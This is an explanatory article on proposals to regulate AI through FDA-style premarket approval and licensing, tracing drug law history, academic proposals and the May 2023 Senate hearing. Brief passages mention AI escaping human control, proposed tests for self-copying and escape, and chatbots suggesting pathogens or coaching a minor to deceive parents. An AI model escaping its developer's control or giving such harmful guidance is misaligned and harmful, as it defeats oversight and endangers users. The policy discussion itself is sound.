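# FDA-style premarket approval and licensing proposals for AI, and who backed them

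## What do premarket approval and licensing mean, and how does the FDA use them?

Premarket approval means that nobody may sell or release a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. The best-known American example is the approval of medicines by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency for food, drugs and medical devices. Since 2016, legal scholars, AI critics, AI companies, safety advocates and legislators have proposed requiring similar government permission for some algorithms or AI models. Many of them want that permission to be a license, which the government can later revoke. White House officials have also made the FDA comparison, but the Hoover Institution notes that the president's June 2026 order on frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time) rules out reading it as authority for mandatory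 licensing.

Drug approval has many parts, and a proposal for AI can borrow one of them and leave the rest.

### How a drug reaches the market

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an FDA approval for it is in effect. The agency's control starts well before approval. A company first studies the compound in the laboratory and in animals, mainly to learn how toxic it is. It then files an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results and the plan for testing on people. A board of scientists and non-scientists must also review the plan to protect the research subjects. According to Ohio State University's *Drug Development Process*, researchers cannot recruit anyone until 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or until they have met all of the agency's requests.

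Human trials before approval come in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and tolerance, normally in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose, in people who have the disease. Phase 3 is larger and longer, with 300 to 3,000 participants, and yields most of the safety data. Roughly 25 to 30 percent of drugs move on from Phase 3, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research.

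Even a large trial can miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will miss it about three times in four.

After the trials, the company applies for approval. The application must include full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's composition, a description of how and where the company makes the drug, and the proposed label. The company must prove that the drug is effective for the uses on that label. The statute, as quoted in the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could conclude that the drug does what its maker claims under the labeled conditions. The FDA therefore approves a drug for an intended use, meaning a stated purpose and population. Evidence that a pill lowers blood pressure in adults,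 for example, does not show that it treats migraine in children.

The FDA then has 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, either to approve the drug or to offer the applicant a hearing. Reviews used to be slower. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) recounts that in 1992 Congress made drug companies pay fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted targets, such as finishing new-drug reviews within ten months by 2002. Drugs for serious diseases can also go through a faster track called accelerated approval. For instance, the FDA can approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, on the condition that the company later confirms that the drug benefits patients.

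After approving a product, the FDA continues to monitor it and can restrict or recall it, which is called postmarket surveillance. Companies must report adverse events, doctors and patients can report them voluntarily, and further trials may run with several thousand patients. A newly discovered risk usually leads to a warning on the label. Sometimes the agency limits how doctors may use the drug, and in rare cases the drug leaves the market. The amended text of the U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the basic drug law, requires an order withdrawing approval to state the findings behind it. Years after launch, the company can still bear the burden of proving that its drug is effective. In one case that went up to the U.S. Supreme Court, the FDA withdrew its approvals of drugs containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant compound, after the maker gave it no well-controlled studies to support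 its claims.

### Medical devices, including those that use AI

The FDA has a more graded system for devices, which already covers much of the AI in medicine. It sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers in every class must register and report adverse events. Only Class III devices normally need full premarket approval, with clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most Class II devices take a lighter route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA compares the devices' intended use, technological characteristics and performance in tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA calls a successful outcome "clearance", which it distinguishes from approval.

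The FDA's third route, De Novo classification, is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no similar predecessor. The agency assesses the device on its own merits and creates a category that later products can use, to which it can attach special controls. On November 30, 2026, it added one such set of controls to its regulations, for software that analyzes images from a swallowed camera capsule; the controls address algorithm failure and false positives, among other risks, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

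The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). It had 950 in August 2024. The FDA warns that the list is not exhaustive. Of the listed devices, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval, so only about one in 77 went through the procedure that most resembles drug approval. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Federal Regulation of Medical Algorithms*, the legal scholar Nicholson Price had instead thought the FDA would probably treat medical algorithms as high-risk devices, and feared that the cost of full approval would drive developers away.

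Clearance tells a patient less than the phrase "FDA-approved AI" suggests. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for public evidence on every AI device they could find on the market by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three had a trial that measured something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. The search covered only public records, and the FDA also holds reports that outsiders cannot read, so the count does not prove that the other devices fail. Still, a 510(k) clearance can rely on an older device that itself had thin evidence, so the lack of evidence can carry over to newer devices.

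Software also changes after release, which fits poorly with how the FDA has traditionally handled both drugs and devices. The agency judges a device at one point in time and generally wants a new submission when the maker alters it. A 2022 law lets makers file a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application, describing the changes they intend and how they will check them. They can then make those changes without a new submission. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that the plans would not cover a move to a different setting or patient population, where an AI system's accuracy may drop.

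The FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI, which produces text or images, through any of these routes by September 2026. The FDA (2026) asked for public comment that August on how it should regulate such devices. Its discussion paper suggested a "competency assessment" inspired by how medical schools and hospitals train and examine physicians, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic.

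### How the FDA got its powers

For decades after the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a medicine without getting the government's permission or submitting any information to it. To remove a medicine from the market, officials had to prove that its label was false. From 1912, if the label claimed a cure, they also had to prove that the seller meant to defraud. Such cases were hard to win. Meadows gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman promoted for diabetes. The government took the seller to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury sided with the seller.

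A bill to replace the 1906 law reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent related to antifreeze. It killed 107 people, many of them children. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA didn't act on an application within a set time, the drug was approved automatically.

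Because of that default in the 1938 rules, an inattentive reviewer could have let thalidomide onto the American market by doing nothing. The drug, a sleeping pill, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in Western Europe. The Merrell Company wanted FDA approval to sell it in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, distrusted the company's safety data. According to Global Health NOW, she kept asking for more data until the company gave up.

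The publicity pushed Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they couldn't sell it until the FDA specifically approved it. According to the FDA's own timeline, in 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess the effectiveness of 4,000 drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 based on safety alone.

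### Five forms of control

Between 1906 and 1962, the rules changed on who had the burden of proof and what happened if the regulator did not act. The main proposals for AI differ on the same two points. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) defines disclosure, registration, audits and licensing. Adding the stop order, which lets the government halt a product that needed no prior permission, gives five forms of regulation that can be roughly ranked by strength.

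| Form of control | What it involves | Who carries the burden of proof | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes information about the system | Users, researchers or officials have to find the fault | The system stays available |
| Registration | The developer tells the government that the system exists | The government has to find the fault | The system stays available |
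| Audit | An auditor checks the system or its developer against a standard | The developer has to satisfy the auditor | Release goes ahead, unless the law makes a passed audit a condition |
| Stop order | The government halts the release or use of a system | The government has to justify the order | The system stays available |
| Prior permission | The developer applies and waits for consent | The developer has to satisfy the government | The system stays off the market |

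Legislators' labels can mislead. American pesticide makers "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs each product's costs and benefits before it agrees, so Guha and colleagues treat the scheme as licensing despite its name. Audits vary even more. An auditor whom the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, so Guha and colleagues want the government to oversee AI auditors in the way that a board already oversees accounting firms. The order of strength is also rough, since a strict audit that a developer must pass before launch restrains it more than an agency's unused power to issue stop orders.

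Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who examined in 2024 whether drug-style rules could suit AI, use "approval regulation" for the strongest form, in which the developer carries the burden of proof and cannot proceed without the regulator's explicit approval. The FDA requires such approval before a company can sell a drug, but human trials may begin if the agency doesn't object within 30 days of the company's application.

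### What a license can attach to

"Licensing AI" can mean different things depending on what needs the license. If a company trains a large model and sells it to hospitals, the government could require the company itself to have a license, much as states license doctors and lawyers after checking their training and character. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed this approach in 2023 for the largest technology platforms.

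A license could instead cover the training run, the long computation that produces the model. The company would need permission before starting, and might have to prove that it could protect the finished model from theft. The argument for requiring permission this early is that a rule about release would come too late if a dangerous model leaked first, and would never apply if the company only used it internally. A license for the model itself would let the company build what it likes but require permission to deploy it widely.

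A license could also cover a particular use. The hospital's tool would need permission to read scans, but the same underlying model could write marketing copy without permission. This is closest to how the FDA regulates devices, but it requires someone to state the use in advance, which developers of general-purpose models often cannot do. Finally, the government can license private auditors to check AI developers, who may not need a license themselves. Some recent bills call these auditors independent verification organizations.

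### Reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates

Support for licensing has come from two groups with different fears. Reliability critics worry mainly that AI makes mistakes and that people trust and deploy it anyway. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system in many American hospitals. According to figures that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

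Catastrophic-risk advocates worry mainly about mass harm from very capable AI, either because someone misuses it or because humans lose control of it. In a widely reported 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens in an hour to students with no scientific training. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia, and doubted that the exercise showed how much danger the chatbots added.

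## Who first proposed a drug-style regulator for algorithms?

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the U.S. Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, made the best-known early proposal. Ahead of a conference at Yale Law School, Tutt's *An FDA For Algorithms* (2016) called for a federal agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective. He made the full argument in a law review article, *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Eric Posner and Glen Weyl had made a similar proposal for finance, "An FDA for Financial Innovation", in 2013. Several other people proposed ways to oversee algorithms at about the same time as Tutt, but most wanted something weaker.

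### Why Tutt thought lawsuits would not be enough

Tutt was mainly concerned with machine learning, in which programmers give a system data and a goal and let it work out its own method. With older software, a programmer who found an error could read back through the instructions to find its source. Engineers hand-tuned most of the features that Deep Blue used to judge positions when it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Giraffe, a chess program from 2015, instead learned to judge positions by playing against itself for 72 hours, and did so about as well as programs that experts had refined over decades.

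Such systems can fail in ways that their makers cannot explain. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", and its engineers could only guess why. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to brake for a truck turning across its path, and the driver died. Perhaps the sensors missed the truck, the software mistook it for an overhead sign, or the car recognized the truck but couldn't stop in time.

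Tutt compared algorithms to drugs. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the pill caused erections, and companies sell some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. A controlled trial can still show whether a drug helps patients, and Tutt thought trials could do the same for algorithms that nobody fully understands.

Tutt thought criminal law and tort law (which covers lawsuits over injuries) would handle these failures badly. Courts judge a driver's negligence by asking what a careful person would have done, but they have no such standard for software making choices no human has faced. For example, a self-driving car might deliberately hit one vehicle to avoid a worse crash. Causes can also be hard to trace. If a hiring program turns down too many women, the reason could be a programming error, training data that reflects past discrimination, or chance.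 Several companies may also share the blame when one wrote the code, another sold the training data, and a third added a human to confirm each decision.

Lawsuits also come after the injury, and Tutt expected them to be too slow for errors that are rare but severe, and for small harms that build up over years. This was largely a forecast, since most of the failures he feared had not happened yet, and he acknowledged that tort law had coped with the arrival of the automobile. An agency would find a black-box system no easier to explain than a court would, but it could demand tests before anyone got hurt.

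Tutt wanted a single federal agency to regulate algorithms, since the states could end up with fifty sets of rules. He proposed a new agency because the existing ones each covered one industry, and the same algorithm might someday both drive a car and fly a plane. He borrowed from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's case for a consumer finance agency, which argued that some existing regulators had the power to protect borrowers and others had the motivation, but none had both. Years after making that case, Warren, as a senator, proposed licensing the largest technology platforms.

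### What the agency could do

Tutt's agency would have powers of three kinds. It would sort algorithms into classes and set standards for them, it would require disclosure and restrict how people used them, and it would decide whether the most dangerous could go on sale at all. For the sorting, Tutt sketched this scale:

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows a fixed set of instructions |
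| 1 | Grey box | Varies in its behavior, but people can easily predict and explain the variation |
| 2 | Black box | Behaves in ways that people find difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a human questioner that it is human |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself, and then use the improvement to improve itself further |

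Most algorithms would fall at the low end of the scale and face no federal scrutiny. However, the scale is based on complexity, which is a poor guide to danger. A lender using a simple fixed formula can wrongly deny loans to thousands of people, even though the formula is much simpler than a black-box film recommender. Tutt also wanted the agency to consider potential harm, including harm from misuse, but didn't work out how to combine complexity and harm.

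The standards would depend on what the algorithm did. A hiring algorithm would have to show with 95 percent confidence that it did not underrepresent any legally protected group by more than 20 percent, a figure Tutt took from existing federal guidelines on hiring. A stock-trading algorithm would need a reliable estimate of how much its returns would vary, which its maker would report to investors. The agency could also write guidelines for making algorithms explainable and for dividing liability among programmers, distributors and users.

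The agency could require different levels of disclosure. At the lightest level, an outside organization would certify the code or training data and keep it secret. At a middle level, a company would publicly describe how its algorithm works and which errors it is most likely to make, much as listed companies describe their business to investors. At the heaviest level, the agency could override state trade-secret laws and order a company to publish technical details. Tutt adapted these options from *The Black Box Society*, a 2015 book by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who later argued for licensing too.

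### A self-driving car under Tutt's scheme

A self-driving car would probably count as Type 2 and can kill people, so it is an obvious candidate for approval before sale. The agency would first set a performance standard. Tutt's sample standard, based on American traffic in 2012, requires fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles. The maker would have to show with 95 percent statistical confidence that the car met the standard, using studies it designed with the agency.

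That would require the maker to log about 265 million miles without a fatal accident, assuming that fatal accidents happen at random and at a constant rate. At exactly 1.13 per 100 million miles, the chance of driving *m* hundred million miles without one is e^(−1.13*m*), which falls to 5 percent when *m* is about 2.65. One fatal accident would raise the total to about 420 million miles. (In the earlier blog post, Tutt had asked how many thousands of miles a car should log before it was ready for the road.) Injuries are far more common, so 3.7 million miles without one would be enough to meet the injury standard.

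Few makers could drive that far before they had anything to sell. The agency would have to allow supervised trials on public roads, as the FDA allows trials on patients, or accept simulations or weaker evidence. After one of its cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google ran thousands of variations of the collision in its simulator and adjusted the software. Tutt asked how anyone outside Google could be sure the result was safe.

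The agency could also approve an algorithm for fewer uses than its maker requested. One of Tutt's examples is a cruise-control algorithm approved only for highways. Highway tests show little about how a car handles pedestrians, so the company would need new evidence before selling the algorithm for city driving. Using it outside its approved setting could bring legal penalties. This is stricter than the FDA's drug rules, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA never reviewed.

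If the car crashed, investigators would need to know whether it had made a mistake or had chosen the lesser of two harms. This is one reason Tutt wanted explainability standards at the design stage, when a company can still choose a system whose decisions people can reconstruct.

Like Tutt, the federal highway safety agency was thinking about approval for cars. It published guidance on self-driving vehicles in September 2016, and news reports said it might ask Congress for authority to approve the technology before it went on the road. Tutt welcomed the guidance but doubted the agency would find the expertise to judge the algorithms.

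### Tutt's answers to objections

Tutt expected critics to say that it was too early to regulate, but he argued that algorithms were improving so fast that "too soon" could quickly become "too late". He also expected them to say that algorithms didn't need this kind of oversight, and answered that they need expert review for the same reasons drugs do, because they are opaque, complex and occasionally dangerous. He answered the objection that regulation does more harm than good by arguing that some kind of regulation was inevitable, so the country could choose only between planned and piecemeal regulation.

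Tutt relied more on history than on these replies. Opponents had resisted the FDA at every stage, but Congress expanded the agency's powers anyway after people died. Tutt wanted Congress to act on algorithms before a similar disaster. The history is good evidence that the public tends to demand premarket review after a scandal. It is weaker evidence that such review would do more good than harm for algorithms, because that depends on how well trials predict an algorithm's behavior and how many useful products the review would delay.

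### Weaker proposals from the same years

In 2014, two years before Tutt, the University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo suggested a new agency for robots in *The case for a federal robotics commission*, published by Brookings. He began with Toyota drivers who said their cars had sped up on their own. The highway safety agency couldn't tell whether software was to blame and had to ask NASA, which cleared the software in 2011. Calo thought the government would need such help more and more often. Nevada's first law on driverless cars, for instance, defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to repeal it.

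Calo's commission would have been a small group of engineers and lawyers who advised other agencies, legislators and courts, and directed money to robotics research. It would not have approved anything. Calo shared Tutt's concern about systems whose behavior nobody can foresee, and warned of "victims without perpetrators", people hurt by a robot when no one is legally to blame. But he thought general enforcement would be highly undesirable at such an early stage, though his commission might later become a regulator. Tutt credited Calo's paper as an influence but disagreed with him about what to regulate. Calo thought robots were special because they can physically hurt people, while Tutt thought the problem lay in the algorithms, whether or not they ran in a robot.

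In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer, a practicing lawyer, considered giving an agency the FDA's power to ban products but decided against it because he thought bans would stifle innovation. He proposed voluntary certification instead. If a certified self-driving car hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian would have to prove that someone had been negligent in designing, making or operating it. If the car was uncertified, the pedestrian could collect full damages from any company in the chain, from developer to operator, without proving negligence.

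To get a system certified under Scherer's plan, a company would hand over its complete source code and test results, and the agency would then run its own tests. The agency could certify a system for some settings only, and new versions would go through a faster review. Scherer's plan differs from Tutt's mainly in letting a company sell an uncertified system at its own financial risk, which Tutt's would prohibit.

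Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled on and named after the board that investigates plane crashes. *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (Shneiderman, 2016) opened with a then-recent driverless-car crash as a warning that algorithms can be deadly. According to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, the board would review how algorithms work, investigate their failures and tell the public what it found.

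In his 2017 lecture *Algorithmic Accountability*, Shneiderman called for oversight at the planning stage and continuous monitoring as well as investigation after failures, with the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks as an example. In Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he compared the planning stage to local zoning boards, which review the plans for a house before anyone builds it. That comes close to premarket approval. He later became less sure what form the board should take. In 2019 he told GeekWire that it might instead be a "SWAT team" of algorithm experts who joined other agencies' investigations. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (2023), he asked whether the FDA or another existing agency could do the job.

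### Price's objection from medicine

The FDA already had authority over many medical algorithms, but Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thought its usual methods suited them badly. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, Price (2017) started from much the same problem as Tutt. If an opaque algorithm recommends an insulin dose, neither the patient nor the doctor can easily tell whether the dose is right. Some medical algorithms are accurate, while others rest on faulty science, and buyers lack both the expertise and the company data to tell them apart.

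Price agreed that medical algorithms needed oversight, but he expected the FDA's relatively rigid system to stifle innovation and block more flexible, up-to-date products. He wanted developers to disclose the information behind their algorithms so hospitals, doctors and insurers could evaluate them alongside the FDA and report on how they worked in practice. He and Tutt disagreed partly about which evidence is best, with Tutt putting more weight on trials before release and Price on experience with real patients afterwards.

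The FDA has since put few AI devices through its most demanding review, but the lighter reviews have left outsiders little public evidence to judge. For Price's plan to work, developers would have to release much more, and hospitals would need staff with the expertise to assess it, which disclosure alone does not give a small clinic.

### Unlawful until justified

Gianclaudio Malgieri, a legal scholar at Leiden University, and Frank Pasquale later went further than Tutt on the burden of proof. Their paper *From Transparency to Justification* (2022) proposed that the law presume high-risk AI unlawful until its developer justified it. They turned this into a licensing scheme in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), which cites Tutt as a forerunner. Their definition of "high-risk" came from the European Union's draft AI Act, which covered AI in products such as cars and medical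 devices and in areas such as hiring, education, policing and border control.

To get a license, a company would have to show that its system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The appropriateness requirement goes beyond Tutt's sample standards. Malgieri and Pasquale think the law should forbid some practices outright, and they cite academics' protests against software said to predict criminality from faces. In their view, a regulator could refuse to license a system that worked as advertised, because nobody should use it for its intended purpose.

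Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that banning a product after release can hurt people who have come to depend on it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, and some users reported emotional distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were justified, but that a license requirement would have spared the regulator from choosing between the harm caused by the products and the harm caused by banning them.

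The draft AI Act already required companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them. Malgieri and Pasquale found its list of such systems too rigid, and objected that companies would not have to publish their justification. They wanted a public authority to decide on each application and the public to see at least a summary of the reasoning. License fees would help pay for the regulator.

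Their plan for introducing the scheme weakens it, though. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices. They suggest that a company might have to prove basic fairness and accuracy once its system affected more than a million people. By then the system would already be in wide use, and refusing approval would cause the same disruption as the Italian bans.

### How much catastrophe mattered

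Most of these authors were thinking of car crashes, biased decisions and market failures. Malgieri and Pasquale wrote mainly about discrimination, manipulation and error. Tutt mentioned the fear that an algorithm could improve itself beyond human understanding, and put such an algorithm at the top of his scale. But he said futurists feared this would happen in twenty to forty years, and he thought it was probably a long way off. His sample standards were for cars, stock trading and hiring.

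Scherer took the risk of catastrophe more seriously. He distinguished between a system that its operators can no longer control and one that no human can control. The second could be disastrous if the system's goals differed from ours. He borrowed an example from a standard AI textbook, in which a machine told to minimize human suffering concludes that it should kill everyone. His proposed law aimed to keep AI under human control and aligned with human interests. He also suggested that developers might have to test uncertified systems on computers with no network connection, no access to equipment such as 3-D printers, and capped computing power.

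Still, Tutt proposed mandatory approval, while Scherer made certification optional. Scherer's scheme works best for harms that a company can pay for. A carmaker can compensate the victims of a crash, but the threat of damages adds little deterrence once the harm exceeds the company's assets. Scherer recognized that rules applied after the event might fail against a catastrophic risk. If AI posed one, he wrote, a regime as rigorous as the FDA's drug approval might be necessary.

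## What did the witnesses ask for at the Senate hearing of May 2023?

On May 16, 2023, three witnesses told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee how Congress should regulate AI. Two of them asked for a new federal agency that would review some AI systems before release. One was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The other was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was well known for criticizing the technology as unreliable. The third witness, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

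Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, led the subcommittee. ChatGPT had come out less than six months earlier, and Blumenthal called the hearing the first in a series meant to write the rules for AI. He began by playing a speech that sounded like him, then revealed that software had cloned his voice and ChatGPT had written the words. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he thought Congress had failed to act on social media in time and didn't want it to repeat the mistake. Several colleagues blamed Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

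The hearing was Altman's first public appearance on Capitol Hill, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Altman to testify at Senate hearing next week* (2023). Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

### Kennedy's request for specifics

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that Congress might regulate it anyway and damage it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everyone. He then asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day".

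Montgomery answered first. She said companies should disclose the data they use to train a model and how well the model performs. Kennedy kept interrupting to ask which rules she meant. Montgomery pointed to the European Union's draft AI Act, which would outlaw some uses, and said Congress should define the highest-risk uses and make companies assess the impact of their systems.

Marcus asked for a safety review "like we use with the FDA" before widespread deployment. He said somebody had to look at a product before a company introduced it to 100 million people. He also wanted a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. Finally, he asked for money for research into trustworthy AI, since he thought current systems were poor at behaving ethically and honestly. Kennedy called the safety review "a good one", though he wasn't sure he agreed with it.

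Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. He would also create safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. One test might check whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

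Kennedy later asked in writing for the list of tests a model has to pass before release. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, described OpenAI's process but gave no fixed list. The company set numerical targets for some risks, such as how often the model should refuse, and for others it waited until its understanding of the risk had "converged" and it believed the model was safe enough. So the pass-or-fail tests at the center of Altman's proposal were still largely unwritten, even at OpenAI, and a new agency would have had to develop them or rely on the companies' judgment.

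### What Altman and Marcus agreed on

Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a federal license. Altman agreed that AI tools should need licenses too. Graham then asked whether an agency would be the simplest and most effective way to oversee them. Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about one, and Marcus said "Absolutely". Marcus later said that a developer should have to make a safety case to get a license. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe.

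They also agreed on the need for international oversight. Marcus had been arguing for a global AI agency, and when he raised it, Altman asked to speak and supported him, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Marcus later wrote that Altman had told him before the hearing that he liked the idea. Marcus had urged him to tell the Senate but never expected him to.

Altman and Marcus both worried that licensing could hurt small companies. Altman wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, leaving room for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. Marcus said he fully agreed and also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules keep small competitors out but change little else.

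Marcus had also signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. When Hawley asked about it, Marcus said he cared more about a moratorium on deployment until companies had good safety cases. Altman opposed a fixed-length pause but said a model should have to meet safety standards before training, an earlier checkpoint than Marcus was asking for.

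Fortune (2025) described Altman's testimony at another Senate hearing in May 2025 as "worlds away" from his earlier call for a licensing agency.

### What each wanted the government to check

The witnesses' other answers show how differently their plans would have worked.

| | Marcus | Altman | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | Release to a very large number of people | Capability above a threshold, or computing power as a rough substitute | Use for a high-risk purpose, such as credit or policing |
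| What the developer must show | That the benefits outweigh the harms | That the model passes tests for dangerous capabilities | How the system performs on bias tests and what impact it could have |
| Who checks | A new agency and outside scientists | A new agency and independent auditors | Mostly the company itself, under existing regulators |
| Harms emphasized | Mass deception, manipulation and bad medical advice | Serious harm from future, more capable models | Misinformation and discrimination |

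If a company added a chatbot to a messaging app with 100 million users, and the chatbot was no more capable than others already on sale, Marcus would want a safety review before launch, while Altman would probably not require a license. If the company instead built an exceptionally capable model and used it only in its own offices, it might need a license under Altman's proposal but would not need a deployment review under Marcus's.

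Altman proposed a license "for any effort" but never said whether it would apply to a company, a training run or a model. In his opening statement he suggested licensing both the development and the release of models. When Graham asked whether the agency should be able to take a company out of business, Altman said it clearly should, which implies licensing the company.

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, pressed Altman on where the threshold would be. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power used to make the model, though the government would have to lower the limit as algorithms became more efficient. He thought a threshold based on capabilities would be more accurate but harder to write. Because a regulator cannot test a model before it exists, a license for a training run would have to depend on planned computing power or on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

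Ossoff also asked which capabilities should require a license. Altman, answering off the cuff, named helping to create novel biological agents and influencing people's behavior or beliefs. The second is hard to reconcile with his answer to Senator Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii. He told her that licensing was for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and not for what models could already do. Yet he had told Hawley that existing models' ability to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns. Marcus cited a study, not yet published, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Read broadly, Altman's persuasion threshold could have required a license for GPT-4.

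Marcus's plan had a similar problem, because a rule based on the number of users might miss a free program, whose downloads nobody can predict. His example of a product that needed review was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let AI systems use the internet and write code with little supervision. He wanted an outside agency to be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before anyone released such a program. In his June *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) kept scale as the main test and suggested simple registration for small research deployments.

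### The worst harms they named

Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He said Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman talked about jobs, and Marcus then told the senators that he didn't think unemployment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't told them what his worst fear was.

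Given another chance to answer, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added that this could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction. *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that he had been more explicit about extreme risks elsewhere. The tests he proposed revealed more about such risks than his answer did, because they would check whether a model can escape its developer's control or help design a pathogen, and a model that can do either could plausibly cause mass harm.

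Marcus was much more specific. He warned that AI could produce persuasive lies on a scale that could threaten democracy. He described one chatbot that seemed to have played a role in a suicide, and another that told someone posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. He also wanted research and regulation to cover long-term risks, but suggested AGI might be 50 years away. An FDA-like review suited his concerns because they were about systems already on the market or about to reach it.

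### IBM did not ask for a licensing agency

Montgomery (2023) called it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* compares AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes depend mainly on what they are for, and IBM wanted the same for AI. A restaurant chatbot would face light rules, and a system that helps decide who gets a loan would face strict ones.

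The plan from IBM's Christina Montgomery was the closest of the three to the FDA's focus on intended use, but it did not include premarket approval. Companies would test their own systems for bias and attest that they had done so.

Hirono objected that the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so she could not see how rules based on use would distinguish between the two. This is a serious problem for IBM's approach, because the maker of a general chatbot lets users decide what to do with it.

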